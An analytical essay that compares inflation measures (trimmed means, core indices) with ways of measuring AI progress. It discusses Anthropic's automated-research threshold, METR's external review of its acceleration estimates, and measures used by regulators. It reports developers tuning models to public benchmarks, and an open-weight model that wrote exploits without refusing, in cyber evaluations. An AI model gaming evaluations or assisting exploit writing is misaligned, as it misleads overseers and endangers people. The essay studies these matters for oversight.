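Trimming equal shares from both ends gives an unbiased result only if price changes are distributed symmetrically, and for decades they were not. Many goods were getting cheaper, so the long tail was on the low side and a symmetrical trim gave too high a figure. The Dallas Fed, which publishes the trimmed-mean PCE, corrects for this by removing 31% of spending from the top and 24% from the bottom, shares it set using data from 1977 to 2009.

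During the pandemic, goods prices surged and the long tail of price changes moved to the high side, so the correction made the error worse. The Cleveland Fed estimates that by the end of 2021 the trimmed-mean PCE was about 0.35 points below the trend and the median PCE about 0.15 points below. The CPI versions were between 0.95 and 1.15 points below. Money and Banking concludes that the trimmed mean stayed low while prices rose in more and more categories, and that the Fed waited too long to respond.

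A third of a point seems too little to explain the Fed's delay by itself. The timing was probably a bigger problem. Almuzara and Sbordone show that the trimmed mean and the median both rose later in 2021 than the ordinary core measure. The core measure rose later than the estimate from a New York Fed model that also uses each component's history.

The measures disagreed again in 2026. Over the 12 months to May, the trimmed mean rose by 2.4%, the core index, which excludes food and energy, by 3.4%, and the headline index by 4.1%. Inflation was close to the Fed's target by the trimmed mean and about twice the target by the headline index. The trimmed mean usually runs above the core index, but this time it was one percentage point below. Tariffs had raised goods prices broadly since 2025, and the Dallas Fed, which publishes the trimmed mean, advised caution in reading it. The trimmed mean therefore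 deserved less trust than usual, though the gap alone could not show how much less.

### The case against core measures

Bullard (2011), then president of the St. Louis Fed, argued in *Measuring Inflation* that the Fed should stop emphasising core inflation. He accepted that headline inflation is more volatile, but saw this as a reason to react less to each movement or to look at changes over a whole year. Ignoring volatile prices can also hide a real signal. In late 2008 and 2009, headline inflation fell below zero as the financial crisis hit, while core inflation moved much less and was a weaker warning.

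An index that excludes energy can also understate inflation for as long as energy prices keep rising. A household that has to spend more on petrol has less to spend on everything else, which tends to hold other prices down, and the index then covers only those other prices.

The Federal Reserve had already answered part of this argument in 2007 by noting that even if energy never becomes cheap again, its price does not keep rising at the same rate, so the effect on inflation passes. That is true of a single jump, but Bullard points out that medical care prices in the United States rose faster than other prices for decades, while computing power became steadily cheaper. A filter that treated either trend as temporary would have been wrong year after year. No general rule for excluding prices can determine whether an unusual change is a jump or a trend, because that depends on the particular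 price.

Supporters of core inflation often say it predicts future headline inflation better than headline inflation itself does. *Core Measures of Inflation as Predictors of Total Inflation* (Crone, Khettry and colleagues, 2011) tested this with forecasts from 1996 to 2010. For the CPI, the core measure had smaller errors than the headline measure at all four horizons, from six months to three years, but the difference was statistically significant only at two years. For the PCE, the core measure did slightly worse at every horizon except three years, and none of the differences was significant. The paper also found that food prices had varied less from month to month than the CPI as a whole since 1987, so leaving out only energy would have produced a steadier index than leaving out both food and energy.

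Later comparisons that include the pandemic do not identify a best measure either. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, that Almuzara and Sbordone reported for each measure when predicting headline PCE inflation over the following year. The first two measures are six-month rates.

| Period | Excluding food and energy | Trimmed mean | New York Fed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2007 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
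| 1978–83 and 2020–23 | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.34 |
| 1978–2023 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.35 |

Accuracy depended far more on the period than on the choice of filter. All three measures were at least two and a half times less accurate when inflation was high, which is when a central bank most needs them.

In *Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures*, Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith (2023) tried every whole-number combination of trims from 0% to 50% at each end. Many combinations were statistically as good as the best one over the whole record, but in any given month these measures typically differed by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. They were also slow to reflect a rise in future inflation, and in the great inflations they began to climb only after inflation had peaked. Ocampo and colleagues advise policymakers to report the range across several good measures, since past accuracy gives no reason to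 pick one.

### Ten benchmarks and one outlier

All of these economists wrote about prices. The example below and the conclusions about AI apply their filters by analogy and are not published findings.

Suppose the best scores on ten equally weighted benchmarks rose over the past year by 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 38 percentage points.

| Measure | Benchmarks it uses | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
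| Mean (headline) | All ten | 11 |
| Median | The middle two | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | All except the 6 and the 38 | 8.25 |

If the usual gain is about 8 points a year, the headline figure suggests that progress has sped up by more than a third, while the other two suggest that almost nothing has changed. Excluding a fixed set of benchmarks could give either answer. Suppose analysts had decided years ago to leave out two benchmarks with a history of erratic scores, and these gained 7 and 9 this year. The average of the other eight would be 11.75, even further from the typical benchmark's gain than the headline figure.

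The 38-point gain may not be unusual, because scores rise fastest in the middle of their S-shaped curve. A benchmark that goes from 31% to 69% gains 38 points, and one that goes from 90% to 98% gains only 8. In log-odds, the first gain is 1.6 and the second is 1.7. An analyst who trimmed the percentage-point gains would discard the first benchmark as an outlier, although the second had improved slightly more. The analyst should convert the scores to log-odds before trimming, and check that the testing software and settings stayed the same. Price statisticians don't need a similar conversion, because a 38% rise in price is the same proportion wherever it starts.

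If the 38 survives these checks, trimming it may still be a mistake. EconSnapshot's *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean* (2026) says the deepest objection to trimming is that an extreme price change may be "the leading edge of tomorrow's trend". It disputes this objection by citing Michael Bryan's rule that every price is driven by its own circumstances. The rule is less convincing for AI skills, because one new training method can improve several skills, one after another. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 showed up clearly on ARC Prize's first puzzle test, and large gains in maths and coding followed. An index that had trimmed the puzzle test as an outlier would have lost an early warning.

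An acceleration that spread across benchmarks would also show up in the three measures at very different times. In the next table, a growing number of the ten benchmarks gain 38 points, starting with those already rising fastest.

| Benchmarks gaining 38 points | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 8 | 11.75 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 8 | 19 |
| 6 | 25.6 | 38 | 26.5 |

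The median stays at 8 while four of the ten benchmarks speed up, then jumps to 38 as the change reaches the majority. The trimmed mean rises as soon as a second benchmark speeds up, but that is because it drops only one benchmark at each end. If it dropped three at the top and two at the bottom, roughly as the Dallas Fed does with prices, it would still show a gain of 8 with two benchmarks accelerating. Heavier trimming protects better against a single odd result but delays the warning of a real change.

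Reporting a range, as Ocampo and colleagues recommend, would help. With one outlier, trimming one, two, three or four benchmarks from each end gives results between 8 and 8.25. With four benchmarks accelerating, the same trims give results from 8 to 19. A narrow range well below the mean suggests one or two benchmarks account for the difference. A range that widens from one year to the next suggests the acceleration is spreading, even if the median hasn't moved.

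Time provides more evidence about the 38 itself. In the simplest model that Almuzara and Sbordone describe, analysts revise their estimate of the trend by a fraction κ of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + κ × (latest figure − old estimate)

The fraction, κ, equals (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2, where q is the variance of real changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, κ is 0.62, and if the noise has ten times the variance, κ is 0.27. Suppose the outlying benchmark used to gain 8 points a year and its κ is 0.27. After the gain of 38, the estimate of its trend rises from 8 to about 16. A second gain of 38 would raise the estimate to 22, while a return to 8 would lower it to 14. This method gives the 38 partial weight, but the analyst has to know how noisy the benchmark is. Few benchmarks last long enough for an analyst to estimate this, whereas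 US price data go back more than sixty years.

### Where AI differs from prices

Statisticians weight a price index by what households say they buy, so if rent takes up a third of the average budget, it gets about a third of the weight. These weights give headline inflation a definite meaning even when it is volatile. People don't buy AI skills in a standard basket, so the ten benchmarks have equal weights only for convenience.

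Changing the weights can matter more than choosing a filter. The nine ordinary benchmarks in the example gain 8 points on average. If the tenth has a weight of 1%, the weighted mean is 8.3. If it has a weight of 60%, the weighted mean is 26 and the weighted median is 38. Analysts could weight skills by the wages employers pay for them, which would suit a study of employment. But skills such as designing a pathogen, which hardly anyone is paid for, would then get almost no weight, even though a security official may care about them most. The developers of an AI index must choose its basket themselves, so the index is a headline figure only in the sense that it includes everything they chose.

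Prices and skills also differ in how often a jump reverses. The real price of oil in the United States had no upward trend between 1970 and 2004, and nearly every spike later reversed. Gains in AI skills rarely reverse. A company may withdraw a model, or release one that is worse at some task, but developers still know how to build the better one.

Central banks mostly control the rate at which prices rise, but many AI risks depend on the level of capability. Suppose the outlying benchmark gains 38 points on a suitable long scale this year and 8 points in each of the next three. An analyst predicting the next year's gain would be right to ignore the jump, because the pace has returned to normal. But the total gain is 62 points instead of 32, and the extra 30 points remain. If the benchmark measures the ability to break into computer networks, a regulator who looked only at the core trend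 would miss the most important event of the four years. The Federal Reserve's reply to its critics, that a permanent jump in prices has only a temporary effect on the inflation rate, would not address the regulator's concern, which is the level.

Another difference makes ordinary trimming unsuitable for AI. Prices can fall as well as rise, so both tails contain large changes. The best score on a benchmark never falls, so the smallest gain is zero, while the largest may be very large. The long tail therefore tends to be on the high side, as it was for prices in 2021, and a symmetrical trim tends to understate the average gain. Analysts could cut more from the bottom than from the top, but they would have to set the shares using past data. The Dallas Fed did the same, and its correction moved the estimate in the wrong direction when the pattern changed.

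Researchers also choose benchmarks in response to the models, replacing mastered tests with ones that today's models can just begin to solve, where the next large gains are likely. Price indices add new products too, but spending limits their influence. Ocampo and colleagues note that new categories, such as personal computers, which entered the PCE data in 1977, often start with almost no spending and so almost no weight. A new benchmark in an equally weighted index has full weight from the first day. AI companies also train models to score well on well-known benchmarks, whereas shops do not usually set prices to change the inflation figures. An outlying gain may therefore mainly reflect where a company has directed its effort.

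Filters that compare components with each other cannot remove errors that affect all of them. Almuzara and Sbordone make this point about prices, and it applies more strongly to AI, because one company's model may hold the record on most benchmarks. If new testing software adds 5 points to every score, no benchmark stands out, and the mean, the median and the trimmed mean all rise by 5 points.

The filters are still useful despite these differences. A large gap between the mean and the median is an easy way to see that a few benchmarks are driving an index, and it helps analysts decide which results to examine. But trimming works for prices because economists have good reason to think that most extreme price changes are temporary. Without similar evidence for AI, analysts should investigate outliers and keep them in the published results.

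### A public target and an internal gauge

Central banks have largely stopped looking for one inflation measure that serves every purpose. Money and Banking distinguishes two uses. A public target lets people hold the central bank to account, so it should be simple, broad, familiar, quickly available and rarely revised. An internal gauge helps the bank judge the inflation trend, so it should be accurate and early, even if few people could calculate it.

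Headline inflation suits the first job despite its noise. Bullard objected to core inflation partly because people buy petrol and groceries constantly and will not trust a central bank that seems to ignore those prices. Nearly every central bank with an inflation target sets it using a headline index. The Bank of Canada targets total CPI inflation and calls its core measures an operational guide for reaching that target, not a replacement for it.

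A public target consists of an index and a number, and the number has to suit the index. The CPI overstates the rise in the cost of living by about 0.85 points a year and the PCE by about 0.5. A target of 2% therefore allows about 1.15% of true inflation on the CPI and 1.5% on the PCE. Fed officials agreed on 2% in 1996 without deciding which index it applied to, and adopted the formal PCE target only in 2012. A threshold in an AI rule would have the same weakness if lawmakers chose the number before the measure.

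The internal gauge can be as complicated as needed, and analysts can change it when it stops working. Money and Banking still recommends that the Fed publish its methods, along with the skew of price changes and how widely prices are rising, so that outsiders can see when a filter is failing. The 2021 episode shows why the internal gauge should stay separate from the public target. If the trimmed mean had been the Fed's public target, the Fed would have had to either keep a formula that understated inflation or, in the middle of a surge, change the measure the public judged it by.

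## A company safety threshold tied to the slope of an index

Anthropic has a safety threshold that depends on how fast AI is progressing, and it compiles most of the evidence itself. The public, by contrast, judges the Federal Reserve by price indices that government statisticians compile. During 2026, Anthropic's measurements approached the threshold, and outsiders disagreed about how to interpret them.

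### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automation.

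The acceleration test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that still faster progress seems likely. The baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

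Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold. If computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which equals three normal years of improvement. Researchers would therefore have to do much more than double their output. Anthropic reworded the threshold in version 3.1 because readers could take the earlier text to mean doubling researchers' productivity.

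The threshold does not specify an index, so Anthropic has to judge what counts as the rate of progress. If progress meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and externally reviewed risk reports. Development does not stop automatically, but Anthropic promises to delay it as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

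### Anthropic's index and its slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic published its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that part of the card, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few shared tests and models connect the internal results to Epoch AI's public ones.

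Anthropic uses a slope ratio to look for acceleration, as the Rosetta Stone paper does. In the paper, software finds the best date for the break between the two lines. Anthropic instead picks an earlier model as the breakpoint, which leaves one more choice to the analyst.

That choice can matter a lot. Suppose four models, released six months apart, score 130, 136, 142 and 148 points on an index, a steady rise of 12 points a year. A fifth model, released three months later, scores 154, three points above the old line. A sixth, released three months after that, scores 155. The table gives the slope ratio if the analyst draws one straight line up to the breakpoint and another from there to the newest model.

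| Breakpoint | Ratio after the fifth model | Ratio after the sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Third model | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Fourth model | 2.00 | 1.17 |

With the latest breakpoint, the rate of progress seems to have doubled, but three months later the doubling has almost disappeared. If the sixth model had scored 153, it would not have set a record, so an analyst who counts only record-setting models would have left it out and the ratio would have stayed at 2.

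Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview vary in the same way. The slopes are in AECI points a year.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 deserves little weight because the later line covers only two months, in which it rises by about 11 points. If the score for Mythos Preview were 3 points too high, the ratio would fall to roughly 3.1. An error of that size is quite possible, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. The other two ratios are more reliable, but they fall on either side of 1.9, so whether progress had doubled depends on which of two neighbouring models is chosen.

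*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic had mistakenly given the index's anchor value of 130 to the newer of two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of the original. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which may explain why the slope up to Opus 4.6 was 13.6 points a year there instead of 15.7. Stretching the index's scale multiplies all slopes measured on it by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between them.

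### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On the corrected scale, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through earlier Claude models, which is about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and didn't change the slope ratio.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the jump. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after trailing on the ECI. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large, and a company can't keep increasing model size that quickly. More worryingly, models might have learned general skills for handling long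 tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress had become self-reinforcing.

Todd thought chance, catching up and the larger training run were the most plausible explanations for the bend. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the gain at about 1.6 times. Todd estimated that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, far too little to explain what looked like six months of progress in two months. Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers.

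The catching-up explanation also shows why two charts appear to conflict. Mythos Preview was well above the trend on Anthropic's chart, but Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale and found it roughly on trend. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that both charts use the same scores from Anthropic. The converted chart compares Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic's compares it only with earlier Claude models. A company that has fallen behind can speed up sharply without moving the industry's frontier any faster than before.

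Tuning to internal tests is harder to rule out. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than the public one. If Anthropic used those tests to guide its training, scores on them could rise faster than ability on other tasks. Todd suggested METR's 80% horizon as an outside check and said that a horizon of about six hours would also amount to six months of progress in two months. METR measured a horizon only about half as long for an early version of the model, which is weak evidence of tuning.

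Opus 4.7's near-normal score fits the idea that size caused the jump, because Opus models are in a smaller class than Mythos. But later releases made a single jump less convincing as a full explanation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and a card for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's smallest class, gave about 1.7.

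### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the most thorough outside assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

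METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish was the slope ratio of 1.9 on Anthropic's index, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR also counted recent unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that these models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by less than two points. dprkay takes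 them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

The choice of analysis affects METR's ratio about as much as statistical noise does. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic catching up with its rivals could also explain part of the difference. An official interested in Anthropic's own research should look at the higher ratio, while one interested in how fast the industry's best models are improving should look at the lower one.

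The slope of an index is not enough to identify the cause of a rise, which could be automated research, a larger training budget or a good idea from one employee. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

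The public can't properly assess that 80%, because the evidence for it is largely secret. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and to list important evidence it could not discuss. METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk, which makes it less likely that Anthropic suppressed an unwelcome verdict. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

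### From "not yet" to "expected"

Before Anthropic had an index, it relied on weaker evidence. METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which the slope ratio at least addresses. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since supported it.

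Anthropic's next public verdict was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the risk report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

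METR was right about this. No index can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the interval around a similar estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report, so successive verdicts were not based on quite the same test.

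Part of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compared research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares current progress with past progress. Suppose progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by only about 1.6. Both figures could then be roughly right. The policy's phrase "the rate we'd expect" could mean the rate without AI, and on that reading a ratio of 1.9 clearly falls short of the threshold.

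Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the policy differently and argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument relies on METR's estimate that progress is roughly twice as fast as before and on its view that AI is the main cause. Cotra's reading of the comparison with past progress is fair, but the doubling remains uncertain.

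Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce a doubling. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

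Staff at Anthropic informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which fits that estimate surprisingly well. But this is weak confirmation, because METR's trials found that developers can badly overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain of about fortyfold. If that is right, even a true twelvefold gain would not have been enough.

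In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market flotation that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects.

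Acting on a forecast lets a company respond sooner. A slope reflects the work that went into existing models and gives little indication of how much those models will speed up the next ones. A company that waited for several releases to confirm a doubling might learn of it a year late. But outsiders find a forecast even harder to check than a slope. An auditor could reproduce the scores behind an index reading, while a forecast depends on plans and unreleased models that only the company and a few invited reviewers can see.

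The statement also does not make clear whether a heavily redacted risk report on current models needs an external review if the doubling is expected from future models. The policy requires that review when the report covers models that cross the threshold.

### Company measures and outside checks

Anthropic chooses the benchmarks in its index, runs most of the tests, picks the breakpoint and decides whether the result counts as a doubling. It has commercial reasons to prefer a low reading, which avoids extra obligations, and perhaps also a high one, which may impress investors. None of this shows that Anthropic has manipulated the figures, and in November it declared the threshold met while its index was still slightly below 2. But a less scrupulous company would have the same flexibility.

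When Anthropic introduced the index, it published the results only as a chart, so a statistician had to read the values off it. Publishing the scores would let outsiders test different breakpoints, but they would also need to know which benchmarks were added to the index and when. Otherwise they could not tell an acceleration from a change in the benchmarks.

The policy's external reviews go further than publishing a table would. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive risk reports with only legally necessary redactions. They can criticise the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic still selects them, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the choice.

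The question of who measures progress became more urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Without a shared measure of pace, companies could not show that they were keeping to an agreement to slow down. The share of research led by Claude, which Anthropic put at 26% in August, is a possible early signal. But it measures how companies work, and a company could automate much of its research without improving its models any faster.

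In November, OpenAI included its own index, the OpenAI ECI, in its report on research acceleration. The report lists the index as an output of research, along with lines of code changed and experiments run, and lists the use of AI agents as an input. This separation is useful because a company could use far more AI and write far more code but still make little extra progress.

Points on two companies' indices are comparable only if the companies put their models on a common scale. Slope ratios have no units, so a regulator could in principle compare OpenAI's with Anthropic's, but both companies would first have to use the same baseline period and breakpoint rule, and similar kinds of test. They would also have to agree on whether unreleased models count, since including them raised Anthropic's ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

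## Choosing a measure for a decision and acting when measures disagree

Anthropic could base a threshold on its own measure, but a public official has to defend the choice of measure to people who would prefer a different answer. The official also has several decisions to make, and the best measure for one may be nearly useless for another.

### Six criteria for a policy measure

A good policy measure is relevant to the harm or benefit at issue, has a record of predicting later results, and is available early enough to act on. It comes with an error range, and outsiders can check it. Developers can't easily raise it without improving the ability it is meant to measure. The ratings below are judgements, and some are close calls.

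| Criterion | Composite index | Time horizon | Single benchmark | Real-work data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Good for overall pace, weak for one hazard | Good for unaided software work | Good if the test matches the question | Good for employment |
| Record of prediction | Fair | Fair | Weak | Too short to judge |
| Timeliness | Good | Weak above 16 hours | Good until saturation | Weak |
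| Resistance to gaming | Fair | Fair | Weak if public, better if hidden | Fair |
| Public checkability | Good | Fair | Good if public, weak if hidden | Weak |
| Stated error range | Good | Good, but often wide | Varies | Rare |

Composite indices and time horizons rate only "fair" for prediction because their trends have continued upward but changed pace in 2024. Forecasts from single benchmarks do worse because how fast a score rises depends on where it is on its S-shaped curve. Companies' data on real work go back only months, and OpenAI has already changed its method once.

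Measures that the public can check are often easier to game. If a tester publishes the questions, anyone can repeat the test, but developers can also train on them. An April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how much this might matter. The model looked about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

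| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public, maths) | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 (public, maths) | 94% | 96% |
| PortBench (hidden, software) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (hidden tasks, puzzles) | 63% | 46% |

Training on public questions may explain only part of this pattern, because the hidden tests cover different skills and the maths exams are close to saturation. But *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 on public ones. An official who has to choose should usually prefer hidden questions and let an independent auditor inspect them.

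Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because an irrelevant measure is useless however well it does on the other criteria. A health ministry can't use an index of maths ability to judge whether AI gives safe medical advice, even if the index is precise, public and timely.

### Timing a general law

A general AI law takes years to pass and covers many skills, so its drafters mostly need to know how fast frontier models are improving. A composite index suits them best, because one surprising result moves it only a little. Time horizons are a useful second measure, since legislators can picture a task that takes a person a week.

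*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, says that if they can follow only one indicator, it should arguably be METR's time-horizon chart, and that they should watch its slope more than the latest point. Its best reason is that much of AI research is software engineering, so AI that gets better at software could speed up AI development as a whole. The explainer was written when the longest horizon was 12 hours, and it warned that METR was already running out of hard enough tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but until those have a track record, it is risky to judge the current pace by the chart alone.

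The explainer's forecasts also show why a law must define its units. According to the explainer, AI will complete week-long tasks in 2028 if the trend continues. That date fits a calendar week of 168 hours, if task length starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months. But METR counts working time, and on the same trend models would reach a 40-hour working week in early 2027. A legislator who took "week-long" to mean a week's work would plan for a date more than a year too late.

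### Judging a specific hazard

A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know what a model can do now, and general indices can be misleading about that. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index when it was released in July 2026. That month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the model's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

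Developers can also separate the two kinds of ability on purpose. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, reduced the next version's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. A general index would barely reflect this change.

A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. Firefox developers often publish the code for a security fix before the browser's users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A regulator who considered only how far GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier would have missed this danger.

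Even on a relevant test, the average score may not be the right trigger for a rule. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and earns credit for up to 16 achievements on each, from causing a crash to running its own code. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. A model that crashes the browser every time could have the same average as one that takes full control in a few cases, although the second is far more dangerous. A rule should therefore specify which achievement triggers it.

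The regulator must also decide whether to test with safeguards on. CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but did not refuse any of ten exploit-writing tasks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Full ability is therefore the better guide to risk for open models, while for closed models a regulator needs results both with and without safeguards.

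### Planning for changes in employment

Labour ministries need to know which jobs AI can do at a standard and price that employers accept. Epoch AI's trial on its own work is a useful small-scale example of how to test this. Each AI got its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Mantell and Stewart report in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

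A ministry could commission similar trials in accounting, law and customer service, and repeat them each year with the same tasks and judges. Wages and vacancies would show whether employers were changing their behaviour. Some labour policies don't need a forecast. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays out more when more people lose their jobs, regardless of the ECI. But retraining takes years, so a ministry can't wait for the unemployment figures before starting it.

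### The lag between open and closed models

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

Raschka calculates an open model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points on the Progress Index, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

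The lag depends on when it is calculated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. If no better open model appeared for three months after that release, the lag would pass 150 days even though no laboratory had sped up or slowed down. Comparisons should consistently use either the lag at release or the current lag.

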